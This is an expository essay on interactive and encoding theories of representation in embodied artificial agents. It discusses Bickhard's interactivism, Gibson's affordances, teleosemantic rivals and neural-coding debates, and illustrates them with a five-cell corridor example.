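# Interactive and encoding accounts of representation in embodied artificial agents

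## What the two accounts say

In cognitive science and artificial intelligence, a representation is a state inside an agent that is about something else, usually something in the agent's surroundings. For example, a self-driving car's software has states that are about the road signs ahead. Researchers disagree over what makes such a state about something. On an encoding account, the state represents something by corresponding to it or standing in for it, as a stored copy or a code does. On an interactive account, it represents by indicating what outcomes would follow from the agent's possible actions.

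There are many encoding accounts, and they differ over which correspondence matters: statistical covariation, causation, a law of nature, or a shared structure like that of a map and its terrain. The interactive account has fewer defenders, and its most developed version is the interactivism of the philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard. In *Interactivism*, Bickhard says that representation begins when an animal has several things it could do next and needs an ongoing indication of which are possible. He accepts that codes exist but argues that they cannot be the basis of representation, because a code works only for someone who already knows what it stands for.

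### Agents, states and models

An agent is anything that senses and acts in pursuit of a goal, whether an animal, a robot or a program in a simulated room. At each step it receives an observation from its sensors and takes an action. The state of the environment is the full situation at that moment, including everything needed to predict what happens next. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its actions. An embodied agent senses and acts through particular sensors, limbs and skills, which limit what it can observe and do.

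Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, usually combines these pieces into a Markov decision process. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, give the standard definition of this process as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a transition model P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from actions, and a learned transition model is the simplest example.

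In this definition the agent observes the state itself. Robots seldom can, because a camera shows the front of a cupboard but not what is inside. Such an agent needs some memory, which a neural network can keep in its latent state, a vector of numbers that summarises its inputs so far. The two accounts disagree about how this latent state inside the agent comes to represent the state of the environment outside it.

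Researchers mainly use probes and interventions to examine a latent state. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the state. An intervention is a deliberate change to the state, made to test whether behaviour changes as expected.

### A corridor of five cells

For example, an agent might occupy one cell in a corridor of five, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It has two actions, left and right. Each action moves it one cell, except that moving left in cell 1 or right in cell 5 leaves it in place and produces a bump. The agent senses only whether it has just bumped.

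In the transition model, a move right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 with probability 1, and a move right from cell 5 leaves the agent in cell 5 with probability 1. If the wheels slipped one time in ten, the move from cell 3 would lead to cell 4 with probability 0.9 and leave the agent in cell 3 with probability 0.1.

Two agents in the corridor could store different information. The counting agent stores the number of its cell. To find that number, it can walk left until it bumps and record 1. It then adds one for each move right and subtracts one for each move left, leaving the number unchanged whenever it bumps. The anticipating agent stores only which moves would end in a bump if it made them now.

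| Cell | Counting agent stores | Anticipating agent stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | left would bump, right would not |
| 2 | 2 | neither would bump |
| 3 | 3 | neither would bump |
| 4 | 4 | neither would bump |
| 5 | 5 | right would bump, left would not |

The anticipating agent has the same entries for cells 2, 3 and 4. This makes its record compact but hard to maintain, because after moving right from one of these cells, the agent cannot tell from its old entries whether it has reached the end. To keep the entries correct, it would also need predictions about longer runs of moves.

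Anyone who knows the layout can convert the counting agent's record into the anticipating agent's, since the number 1 means that a move left would cause a bump. If the anticipating agent also predicts the results of longer runs, its record can be converted into the counting agent's. For example, cell 3 is the only cell where the first bump comes on the third move in either direction. A defender of the encoding account could therefore describe the anticipating agent's entries as a coarse code for position, and a defender of the interactive account could describe the counting agent's number as shorthand for expectations about bumps. Reading the agents' memories is not enough to choose between these descriptions.

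### Affordances

The interactive account resembles several older theories. Charles Sanders Peirce, the nineteenth-century founder of American pragmatism, held that the meaning of a concept lies in the practical effects we would expect its object to have, and Bickhard calls his own approach "roughly Pragmatic". Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist of child development, held that children build knowledge of objects by acting on them, and argued against treating knowledge as a copy of the world. James J. Gibson, the American psychologist of perception, proposed that when we look at things we ordinarily perceive what we could do with them. Bickhard and a co-author later wrote a book about Gibson that uses his theory to show how the encoding and interactive perspectives differ.

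Gibson coined the noun "affordance." *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), the chapter that became the standard statement of the idea, defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, for good or ill. For an artificial agent, an affordance is an action possibility that an environment offers to an agent with a given body and skills. Gibson's first example is the ground. A surface that is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough affords support. All four properties can be described in physical terms, but how large and rigid the surface must be depends on the animal. A pond supports a water bug but not a horse. If the surface is also knee-high, it affords sitting, and knee height differs between a child and an adult. A five-inch cube affords grasping to a human hand, but a ten-inch cube does not, because the hand cannot span it.

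Later experiments measured this dependence. Warren, in *Perceiving affordances*, varied the height of stair risers relative to people's leg length, and a biomechanical model predicted which stairs they judged climbable. Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, describe two people walking through doorways of different widths without turning their shoulders. A narrow-shouldered woman got through a 46.6-centimetre opening on half of her attempts, while a broad-shouldered man needed 55.2 centimetres to succeed as often. On their fitted curves, she would get through the same 50-centimetre doorway nearly every time and he almost never would.

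Bodies also change. The narrowest doorway one woman could squeeze through became wider during pregnancy and narrower again after the birth. Experience matters as well as size. In data from 178 infants walking down slopes, Franchak and Adolph found that walking experience was a better predictor than age of how steep a slope an infant could manage. They conclude that an affordance is a probability of success, which rises or falls with the measurements of the scene, and that a sharp line between possible and impossible is the limiting case. A transition model has much the same form, since it also gives the probability of an outcome for each action in each situation.

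In the corridor, every cell except cell 1 affords a move left, because the cell to its left is open. Khetarpal and colleagues use nearly the same case, a grid in which "move left" succeeds except beside the left wall. If the agent's body were two cells long and its position were recorded by its left end, a move right from cell 4 would now end in a bump in the same corridor, because the other half of the body would already fill cell 5.

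Gibson's affordances are facts about an animal and its environment together, not representations, and they hold whether or not the animal notices them. He disagreed with the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, for whom a postbox invites posting only when someone has a letter to send. Gibson held that the postbox always affords posting, and that a person's needs affect only whether they attend to it. People can also misperceive affordances, as when someone walks into a closed glass door. Gibson thought that light reaching the eye usually carries enough information for an observer to perceive affordances directly, with no inner step that adds meaning to a neutral picture. The interactive account keeps his emphasis on action and adds an internal state, the agent's own indication that an action is possible. In the corridor, the entry "left would not bump" is the agent's anticipation of an affordance,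 the free cell to the left.

### Three questions about an internal state

Arguments about representation often conflate three questions: what information a state carries, what the agent uses it for, and what makes it a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, traces much of the confusion to the different standards these fields apply. Some researchers call any state that carries information a representation. Others require the information to be relevant to a goal and in a format that the rest of the system could use, and still others require that the system actually use it. The review does not rank these standards, arguing that each suits different research.

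Information is the easiest of the three to establish, because it is a matter of statistical dependence. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age, though nobody supposes that the tree represents its age to itself. If the agent is equally likely to be in any of the corridor's five cells, the counting agent's number carries log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, about its position, and the anticipating agent's entries carry about 1.37 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The two records carry the same amount of information about which moves would bump, 1.37 bits. The extra information in the cell number distinguishes among the middle cells, and whether it is worth storing depends on the task. Baker and colleagues make the same point with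 a rat in a maze, where the texture of the walls is irrelevant until the rat has to climb out.

A probe measures this kind of information and some aspects of its format. Researchers usually choose a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent state, because they assume later parts of the network could read the property just as simply. The retina shows why format matters. Its signals contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain must process them through several more stages before a linear probe could recover the object's identity.

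A probe can succeed even if the agent never uses the information the probe finds. Suppose the counting agent patrols the corridor by going right until it bumps and then left until it bumps. This policy needs only the agent's current direction and the latest bump. A probe would still recover the cell number perfectly from the agent's memory, but overwriting a 3 with a 5 would not change the agent's behaviour. If the agent instead turned back whenever its stored number reached 1 or 5, the same overwriting would make it turn round in the middle of the corridor. Neuroscientists have long relied on this kind of evidence. Baker and colleagues note that interfering with area MT of the monkey brain alters the monkeys' judgements of direction, which is part of the case that MT represents the direction of motion.

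A state may carry information that the system uses and still not be a representation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take a widely used list of three criteria from earlier work by Harding: the state carries information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. The reason for the third criterion is that a state that could never be wrong does not seem to represent the world as being any particular way. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues for leaving this criterion out of a diagnostic test. It also argues against tying the criteria to a single task, since that makes the resulting claims less general.

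The encoding and interactive accounts both try to explain what makes a state a representation, but they treat error differently. Suppose someone lifts the counting agent from cell 2 to cell 4 without its sensing the move. An observer can see that its stored 2 is now false, but the agent can find out only by acting. If it moves right twice, it feels a bump that would not occur if it had started in cell 2. Bickhard calls an error that the agent can discover for itself "system-detectable error", and he requires any account of representation to allow for it.

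Intervening on an agent's memory may not show whether its state represents position or possible moves. If someone writes 5 into the memory and the agent turns round, it is behaving as though it were in cell 5, but also as though a move right would bump. Similarly, biologists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum responds to small dark moving spots and helps trigger the strike at prey, yet Baker and colleagues report that researchers still debate what exactly that activity represents. In the corridor, changing the agent's body separates the two readings. If the agent has the two-cell body and is left in cell 4, a state that tracks position should still read 4, while a state that tracks possible moves should now indicate a bump to the right. Such an experiment can show which property a trained network's latent state follows. A defender of the encoding account could accept the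 second result and reply that the state still represents by correspondence, but that it corresponds to a fact about the body and the corridor together.

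## The case against encoding as the basis of representation

A defender of the encoding account can answer most experiments by proposing a different correspondence, as with the two-cell body in the corridor. In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, Bickhard raises a logical objection that, if correct, no choice of correspondence can answer. He argues that "encodingism", the view that all representation is at bottom encoding, is circular.

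### The incoherence argument

Bickhard's standard example is Morse code, in which three dots stand for the letter S. The code is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots and dashes but not letters. The dots mean S only because people who already knew the letter agreed on the pairing. In his terms, the dots borrow their content from the letter, where the content of a representation is what it represents. He has no objection to codes like this. His argument is about what follows if every representation is one:

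1. An encoding represents by standing in for another representation, from which it borrows its content.
2. That other representation may also be an encoding, but in a finite system the borrowing has to stop. Some representations at the bottom must have content of their own.
3. If the bottom representations were encodings, they would have nothing to borrow from. All anyone could say about such an encoding, "X", is that it represents whatever "X" represents, which gives it no content.
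4. Since representation does exist, the bottom representations must be of some other kind.

The same problem arises for readers. Morse code needs a reader, which is not a problem when the reader is a telegraph operator. But Bickhard points out in *Is Cognition an Autonomous Subsystem?* that if the representations in the operator's head also need a reader, there must be a smaller reader inside the head, another inside that one, and so on. Philosophers call this imaginary inner reader a homunculus.

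The argument also has a historical version. The early universe contained no representations, so the ones that exist now must have arisen from things that represented nothing. Encodings cannot explain how this happened, because they only pass on content that already exists. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that our basic concepts must be innate, because learning can only combine and test concepts that the learner already has. Bickhard, in *The Interactivist Model*, replies that evolution must then have created those concepts, and that Fodor gives no reason why a developing brain could not do the same.

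The argument is valid, and few people would dispute that a finite chain of borrowing has to end. The disagreement is almost entirely about the first premise, that an encoding must borrow its content.

### Three descriptions of encoding

The premise is plausible for Morse code but less plausible for nerve signals, because nobody assigned them meanings. Bickhard defends the premise by arguing that three common descriptions of encoding amount to the same thing.

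In the first description, an encoding is a stand-in, like the three dots. In the second, it is something whose content we know, like a cross that marks a church on a map. The map reader's own idea of a church supplies the content, so the cross is a stand-in for that idea. In the third, an encoding is a state that corresponds to something else, often through a law of nature. This description appeals most to scientists because it seems to need no agreement and no reader.

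Bickhard argues that a correspondence becomes an encoding only when someone knows about it, and that this person's knowledge supplies the content. For example, a neutrino detector in a mine produces a count that varies with fusion in the sun. Physicists can treat the count as a code for fusion because they know about neutrinos, fusion and the link between them. Nothing in the count itself specifies what it corresponds to, and Bickhard thinks the same is true of activity in the optic nerve.

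The neuroscientist Romain Brette reached a similar view from his work on hearing. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, he asks what it would mean for a brain to encode the angle of a sound source. The angle would have to be in some unit, but neither degrees nor radians could mean anything to a listener who has never measured it. One could reply that the height of mercury in a tube follows the temperature whatever scale is printed beside it. Brette's example shows that an observer supplies the unit, but it does not show that an observer also supplies the content.

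The genetic code is a harder case for Bickhard. Triplets of nucleotides correspond to amino acids, and cells use this correspondence to build proteins without anyone knowing about it. *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019) reviews a debate in which the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker gave the genetic code as an example of a code in the strict sense, a rule-governed pairing that could have been different. Bickhard regards talk of genes "encoding" proteins as a metaphor for selective control, not representation. He may be right about genes, but he is then requiring someone to know about a correspondence before it counts as representational, which his opponents reject.

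### Why correspondence alone is too little

Even without this requirement, correspondence cannot be enough for representation, because any one state corresponds to many things. When you look at a table, the activity in your brain has causal links to the table, but also to your retina, to the light in front of your eyes, to the table as it was yesterday and to the exploding star that made some of its atoms. Bickhard asks which of these links is the representational one. Brette gives the example of the heart's pacemaker cells, which fire faster when a person runs. Their firing rate corresponds to running speed, but hardly anyone would say that the heart represents speed.

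A natural suggestion is to choose the strongest correspondence. Suppose that an object X affects a brain state S only through the image R on the retina. Then a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(X; S) ≤ I(R; S)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable carries about another. The brain state always carries at least as much information about the retinal image as about the object. If a brain state represented whatever it corresponded to most strongly, it would never represent the object in preference to the retinal image.

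A pure correspondence theory also struggles to allow for error, because the correspondence that makes a representation exist also makes it correct. When someone lifts the counting agent from cell 2 to cell 4, its stored 2 should count as false. But the agent stores a 2 in cell 4 after every such lift, as it does in cell 2, so the theorist could say that the 2 corresponds to "cell 2, or cell 4 after a lift" and is therefore true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theorist can make any apparent mistake correct by adding an "or" to what the representation corresponds to.

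Fodor's solution was that errors depend on correct uses, but not vice versa. A horse on a dark night may trigger my idea of a cow. It would not do so if cows did not trigger the idea, whereas cows would trigger it even if horses never did. Bickhard's counterexample is a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter. The poison can dock in a receptor only because the neurotransmitter can, and the reverse is not true, yet the neuron has not made a false judgement. The example seems to show that Fodor's condition does not guarantee representation, though a theory could still use it alongside other conditions.

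### Functions that select a correspondence

The strongest replies to Bickhard come from teleosemantic theories, which keep correspondence but add that a state has a function, in the sense that a heart has the function of pumping blood. The function determines which correspondence matters, so nobody has to know about the correspondence. On this account, a state is in error when it occurs without the condition it is supposed to track.

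Fred Dretske held that an internal state gets its function through learning. Suppose an animal can push open a door, and food is behind it on half of the animal's visits. When internal state C is active, food is there nine times in ten, but when state D is active, it is there only half the time. Pushing in response to C gets the animal food more often, so learning strengthens the link from C to pushing. For Dretske, C has then acquired the function of indicating food, and it misrepresents when it is active but the food is missing.

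Bickhard replies that the animal has no access to the correlation between C and food, so the correlation cannot be what causes the new link. Only an observer who sees both the animal and the food could appeal to it, and then the observer's own representations would need explaining. An observer does calculate I(X; S) and related quantities, but his reply seems too strong. The link grew because pushes in state C usually brought food, which they did because of the correlation. His point is better applied to the animal after the link has grown, since a lucky run of food, with no reliable correlation behind it, could have left the animal with exactly the same wiring.

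Bickhard presses this point against Ruth Millikan, who explains what a state represents by appeal to evolution and to the part of the organism that uses the state, which she calls its consumer. The mechanism that launches a frog's tongue helped the frog's ancestors survive when there was food in front of them. On a common reading of her theory, the state that triggers this mechanism therefore represents food, and a frog that strikes at a lead pellet has misrepresented the pellet. Bickhard grants that Millikan can explain how a state could be false, but he objects to her account of function. He imagines a lion that comes into existence by chance, identical in every molecule to a lion in the zoo. Its kidneys would filter blood just as well, but on Millikan's theory they would have no function, because they have no evolutionary history. He concludes that functions of this kind make no difference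 to what an organism does. He also argues that an organ must already be useful before evolution can select it, so Millikan assumes the kind of norm she set out to explain.

How much the lion matters depends on what a theory of representation is meant to explain. A Roman coin and a perfect replica weigh the same, but only the coin is evidence of Roman trade. Similarly, explaining why frogs have this strike mechanism requires its history, but explaining what a frog could find out for itself today does not. Bickhard's case is stronger on the second question, because he requires errors to be system-detectable and the frog cannot access content that lies in the past. Millikan can reply that the bad taste of a pellet is enough to change the frog's behaviour, even if the frog has no access to what its state was supposed to represent.

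Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines several of these ideas. Shea begins with outcomes that a system produces robustly and that evolution, learning or the survival of the organism has stabilised. A state's content comes from the correlation or structural match that explains how the system achieves those outcomes. Like Dretske and Millikan, he rejects the premise that content must come from an earlier representation. *The Interactivist Model* (2009) predates the book, but its objection to Dretske, that an explanation needs an explainer, would also apply to Shea. He could reply that the system exploits the relation whether or not anyone explains it. The two accounts also overlap, because Bickhard defines function as a contribution to keeping the organism going, and survival is one of Shea's stabilising processes.

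### Structural resemblance

Other opponents say that a representation shares the structure of what it represents, as a map does. Robert Cummins's example is a toy car that takes a card with a winding groove. A peg follows the groove and turns the front wheels, so the car gets through a maze if the groove has the shape of a route through it. Cummins rejects the idea that content has to be borrowed, since the groove has its shape regardless of what anyone knows. He also allows for error by separating the content from the target, which is what the representation is being applied to, so a card for one maze is wrong when the car is in another.

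Bickhard has two objections. First, the card's structure depends on how the system reads it. If the car read changes in magnetisation along the groove instead of the groove's shape, the same card would have a different structure. Second, the theory does not explain what determines the target. If the purpose of the run were to hit a wall at a certain spot, the card for getting through the maze would be the wrong one.

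Structural matches are also as common as other correspondences. There are 5! = 120 ways to pair the counting agent's five numbers with the five cells of its corridor. Only two of them pair neighbouring numbers with neighbouring cells, one counting from the left wall and one from the right. Taking the agent's actions into account, so that adding one must go with a move right, leaves only one pairing. But the same pattern matches every other five-cell corridor equally well. Bickhard adds that structural matching is symmetric while representation is not. A table, for example, does not represent your thought of it. A defender can reply that the agent uses its numbers to get around the corridor and not the reverse, which is a good answer but relies on use as well as structure.

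### Grounding symbols, or doing without them

Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem is closely related to the incoherence argument. In a 1990 paper, he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. A computer that manipulates symbols by their shapes is in the same position. Harnad proposed connecting the basic symbols to sensory experience, with neural networks learning which features of the input belong to each category. "Zebra" could then be built from grounded symbols for "horse" and "stripes".

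Bickhard thinks Harnad saw the problem but wrongly limited it to symbols. An eye turns light into electrical signals, but the system cannot tell from this conversion alone what the signals are about. Harnad's proposal does explain how a machine could apply the word "horse" to horses without human help. Whether the machine then represents horses again depends on whether a correspondence it learned and uses is enough for representation.

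The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite approach in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), which described robots built from layers that each connect sensing directly to action. In one robot, the lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No layer built a central map, because the robot could sense its surroundings again when needed. Brooks therefore avoids the incoherence argument by rejecting its last step, since if simple intelligence needs no representation, nothing has to supply the content of the most basic representations.

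The patrolling agent from the corridor works in much this way, since it needs no cell number. But cells 2, 3 and 4 feel the same to it, so it could not stop in cell 3 on request without keeping some record of its moves. Brette describes a real case of the same limit. A cat can hear a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second and then turn its eyes towards the source. The sound has gone before the eyes move, so the cat cannot be steering by continuous feedback from it. The blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?* argues more broadly that explanations in Brooks's style have not scaled up to sophisticated abilities. The post criticises the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hope to extend such explanations to much of cognition. Brooks could accept that a robot sometimes needs memory and still refuse to call the memory a representation, so this dispute is partly about what the word "representation"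 means.

### The exchange over neural coding

Neuroscientists regularly say that neurons encode features of the world. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) argues that this way of speaking often misleads them. A neuron's firing rate may correspond to the direction of a moving bar in one experiment, but the correspondence depends on details of the experiment that the firing rate does not carry. The scientist knows these details, but the rest of the brain may not. In their commentary on the paper, *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor*, Mirski and Bickhard (2019) largely agree with Brette but say that the problem affects any model of cognition that relies on encoding, not only models in neuroscience.

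Lee de-Wit and colleagues, who criticized Brette's argument, accepted that an experimenter's ability to decode neural activity proves little, and proposed asking what the brain itself could decode. Brette objects that the brain does not turn its activity back into a description of the stimulus, so "decode" is still a metaphor. He accepts that the language of codes suits some questions about the senses, such as how much information passes through the narrow channel of the optic nerve. He also keeps the idea of representation, and agrees with Mirski and Bickhard that it should rest on anticipated interactions. Several commentators thought he was rejecting representation. He blames this on the habit of treating "representation" and "encoding" as synonyms.

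The habit can also lead to mistakes about the brain. For decades, researchers believed that cells in one part of the auditory brainstem encoded the difference in loudness between the two ears. According to Brette, a 2018 study found that they had been recording from the wrong cells. The cells that send signals onward respond only briefly to sounds from one side. The case shows how a convincing correlation can discourage people from checking how a circuit works, but it does not show that coding is incoherent, since better recordings corrected the error.

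Demetriou, Raftopoulos and Kargopoulos (1999), replying to Bickhard in *Interactions, Computations, and Experience*, call his criticism one-sided for assuming that interactivism is the only proper model of mind. They suggest that different approaches suit different levels of the mind. In practice, this suggestion is compatible with much of what Bickhard says, because he accepts derived encodings, but it conflicts with his claim that encoding cannot be the basis of representation.

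### A direction in a network

Machine-learning researchers make similar claims when they say that a direction in a network encodes a property P. The direction is the list of weights w that a linear probe applies to the latent state h, and the reading along it is z = w · h. The claim usually means that z rises and falls with P over some set of inputs. Bickhard accepted that training, not a designer, creates the correspondences in an earlier generation of neural networks. He still denied that these correspondences give the networks' states content, because only the people who study or use a network know what its states correspond to.

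Like any successful probe, such a result shows that the latent state carries information about P, but not that the network uses it. It also does not show whether z follows P itself or something that usually accompanies P. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), another commentary on Brette, argues that coding is an insufficient guide for building a system that learns to reach goals in a changing environment.

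Training can supply the kind of history that Dretske wanted. Suppose the network's output is az, where a is a weight that training adjusts, and the correct output is t. If training reduces the average of ½(t − az)², each step changes a in proportion to the average of (t − az)z. If a starts at 0, the first step is proportional to the average of tz, which equals the covariance of t and z if z averages zero. The network comes to use z because z correlates with the correct answer, even though nothing in the network registers that correlation. Bickhard could still object that the trainer chose t, so the standard of correctness is the trainer's.

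Training history may not settle what a state represents either. Suppose a robot sets its grip from a camera image, and every large box in its training data was heavy. A direction z in its activations predicts the weight of these boxes perfectly, and the robot uses z to decide how hard to squeeze. When someone hands it a large empty box, z stays high and the robot crushes the box. One researcher could say that z encodes size and was correct, while another could say that it represents weight and was wrong. The correlations in the training data fit both descriptions. If the robot had also predicted, before squeezing, how the box would feel in its grip, the robot itself could detect an error by comparing that prediction with what it felt.

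## Anticipated interactions as representations

Bickhard argues in *Robots and Representations* that anticipation, such as a robot's prediction of how a box will feel in its grip, is the basic form of representation and that all other forms derive from it. Anticipation is possible only when an agent's outputs affect its later inputs, as a robot's grip affects the pressure on its fingers. A program that only labels photographs lacks this feedback. In a robot that has it, the internal state after an action depends partly on the environment, so it may differ from the state the robot was prepared for.

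### How an interaction sorts environments

In *Inter- and En- activism*, Bickhard (2016) quotes his first version of the model, from 1973. That version consists of two finite-state machines, which are devices with a fixed set of internal states and rules for moving between them. One machine is the agent, the other is its environment, and each machine's outputs are the other's inputs. An interaction ends when the agent reaches one of its final states, and which one it reaches depends on both machines.

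For example, the agent in the five-cell corridor might try to move right twice, stopping if it bumps. It ends in state A if it bumped and in state B if it did not. Starting from cell 4 or 5, it will end in A, and starting from cell 1, 2 or 3, it will end in B. The final states therefore divide the starting cells into two groups, and Bickhard calls this division "differentiation". The routine also moves the agent, so whenever it ends in A, it is standing in cell 5. As Bickhard points out, an interaction can produce a situation as well as detect one.

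The final state A picks out the set of environments in which the interaction ends in A. A defender of the encoding account would say that A represents membership of this set. Bickhard denies this, because nothing in A describes a wall or a cell. The agent has made contact with its environment, but it has no content about that environment until it anticipates further interaction. He says the same of sensors, which sort environments without acting on them. He relies on the incoherence argument, so someone who thinks a correspondence can acquire content through use or learning will not accept that A has no content.

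### Indications that can fail

In Bickhard's schematic example, a routine that ends in state A or B is part of a larger system with goals. When goal G202 is active, the system runs strategy S27 after state A and strategy S433 after state B (the numbers are arbitrary). By running S27 after reaching A, the system treats its environment as one where S27 will work. Bickhard calls this an "implicit predication" because the system attributes to the environment whatever properties S27 needs, without listing them. If S27 fails to achieve the goal, the predication was false, and the system can register the failure without an observer.

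Suppose the corridor agent's goal is to touch the left wall, and state A leads it to move left five times, expecting its first bump on the fifth move. From cell 5, the bump comes as expected. If someone lifts the agent to cell 3 before it sets off, the bump comes on the third move, and the agent detects an error. It cannot determine whether someone lifted it or shortened the corridor.

The fault may also lie in the execution. If the wheels slip on one move in ten, all five moves succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so an agent that was right about its position would still see its anticipation fail about four times in ten. System-detectable error therefore shows that something went wrong, but not necessarily that the agent was wrong about the environment. To distinguish the two, the agent could count failures over many attempts or anticipate a range of outcomes. Bickhard allows an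 agent to indicate several outcomes at once, in which case the indication is false only if none of them occurs. Adding outcomes makes the indication less likely to be false but also less informative, and an indication that includes every possible outcome can never be false.

Bickhard thinks this kind of error also answers an old sceptical argument. The sceptic says that we cannot check our representations, because we would have to step outside our minds to compare them with the world. On Bickhard's account, an agent only has to compare the internal outcome it indicated with the one it reached. This works because the indication is only about that outcome. A perfect simulation of the corridor would make the agent's anticipations true, since it would support the same interactions, so the sceptic's question about what lies behind those interactions remains open.

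### The frog's choice

State A triggers S27 directly, so the system has nothing to choose between. Bickhard introduces explicit indications for agents that have several options. A frog that sees a fly might indicate that it could flick its tongue and eat. If it sees the shadow of a hawk, it might indicate that it could jump into the water. When it sees both, it can compare the indicated outcomes and choose the one with the highest priority given its current needs. These outcomes must be internal states of the frog, such as the state that follows swallowing. If the frog had to represent a fly in its stomach, the account would presuppose the kind of representation it is meant to explain.

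Bickhard concludes that, in the general case, an agent can select actions only by their anticipated consequences. This seems too strong. The frog could give each action a score, which hunger or a nearby shadow would raise or lower, and choose well by taking the highest-scoring action, without indicating any outcome. However, a score does not specify what should happen next, so the frog could not use it to discover a mistake unless it treated the score as a forecast, for example of how much food it would get. Bickhard also argues that agents need indications to detect errors, which is a better argument for them than action selection.

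### Are the indications themselves encodings?

Bickhard's account would be circular if indicating an outcome meant representing it. He avoids this with a simple computer architecture. The machine indicates an interaction with a pointer (a stored memory address) to the subroutine that would carry it out. It indicates an outcome with a pointer to a memory location that will contain a 1 if the interaction has that outcome. The machine can then run the subroutine and read that location. If the location does not contain a 1, the indication failed.

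A critic could object that the pointer corresponds to a location and the location to an outcome, so the machine is using a code. Bickhard answers that pointers work functionally, in that the machine follows an address without needing information about what the address stands for. This is a good answer, but a defender of the encoding account can give it too, since the counting agent's stored number also steers the agent without anyone reading it.

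The remaining difference is that the machine can access both sides of the comparison. The counting agent cannot compare its stored 2 with the cell it is in, but it can test what the 2 implies about bumps. An agent with a code can therefore detect errors if it also derives anticipations from the code. The pointer architecture shows that a machine can check an anticipation without any prior representation, but not that a state must be an anticipation to represent something.

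### Webs and the toy block

Bickhard has to explain how an agent could represent an object, since objects do not look much like possible interactions. He begins with indications that depend on each other. I can get a drink from the refrigerator, but only after opening the door. An agent may indicate that one interaction would lead to outcome Q, and that a second interaction would then be possible. When it reaches Q, it can indicate the second interaction directly. These indications can branch and chain into a large web, which Bickhard calls the agent's "situation knowledge". Many are dormant. For example, a frog with no fly in view is still prepared to indicate tongue-flicking if one appears.

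A child's toy block stands out in this web because every part of it can be reached from every other, and the whole survives many of the things the child can do. Suppose each of the block's six faces has a different colour. The child can bring any face to the front with at most two quarter turns, so on seeing the red face, the child also anticipates the other five. If the child puts the block in the toy box and leaves the room, the relations among the faces stay the same, but the child must now walk back and open the box to reach them. Burning or crushing the block destroys those relations. Bickhard adapts this account from Piaget, and holds that for an infant the block is only this organisation of possibilities, because ideas about substances come later.

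On this view, the child sees a block at a glance by anticipating what they could do with it. A good photograph of a block might set up the same anticipations, but they would fail when the child tried to turn the pictured block round. Bickhard treats simpler features the same way. To see a line as straight is to anticipate that moving your eyes along it would leave the same pattern of receptors active on the retina, even if you never make that movement.

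These two properties do not distinguish a small object, such as a toy block, from a place, such as a nursery. A child can also get from any view of the nursery to any other by walking around, and the nursery still exists when the child leaves. But the child can carry the block out of the nursery and cannot move the nursery itself. A full account would therefore have to specify which actions leave which parts of the web of anticipated interactions unchanged, and Bickhard only outlines such an account.

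### Numbers, distant objects and the past

To explain how an agent could represent numbers, Bickhard imagines a system that tries an action three times before giving up. The number three is then present in the system's own workings, but the system cannot interact with itself to detect it. A second system could detect it by interacting with the first, much as the first interacts with its environment, and further levels could be added above the second. This explains how an agent might come to represent "three", but much of arithmetic, such as the claim that there are infinitely many prime numbers, is not about any routine that an agent has run.

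Distant objects fit the model more easily, because a web can contain long chains of actions. An agent might anticipate how a mountain would look after a day's walk, or what a telescope pointed at the moon would show.

Beliefs about the past are harder to explain, because an indication is about what would happen next. My belief that it rained last night could consist in expecting to find puddles or to hear about the rain from a neighbour. But suppose the sun has removed every trace and nobody noticed the rain. The same interactions are then available to me whether it rained or not, so nothing in them seems to make the belief true or false. Bickhard could appeal to what I would have found if I had gone outside last night. That would give the belief a truth value, but if it were false, I could no longer detect the error. In criticising Millikan, he stresses that different histories can leave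 organisms in identical present states, and this point also counts against his own account.

### Does the agent have to maintain itself?

The pointer architecture does not require a living agent. A thermostat could have it if the device turned on a heater and signalled a fault whenever the room was no warmer after ten minutes. In *The Interactivist Model*, however, Bickhard ties representation to systems that help maintain themselves.

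Bickhard contrasts two kinds of stability. An atom stays as it is if left alone, but a candle flame goes out unless something maintains the conditions it needs. Bickhard calls the flame "self-maintenant" because it helps to maintain these conditions, as its heat melts wax and draws in fresh oxygen. A bacterium, unlike the flame, can switch between two activities. It keeps swimming when the sugar concentration is rising and tumbles in a new direction when the concentration is falling. Bickhard calls it "recursively self-maintenant" because it changes what it does to suit its circumstances. Its swimming presupposes that swimming will help to keep it alive in its present surroundings. Bickhard counts this presupposition, which can be false, as a minimal form of representation.

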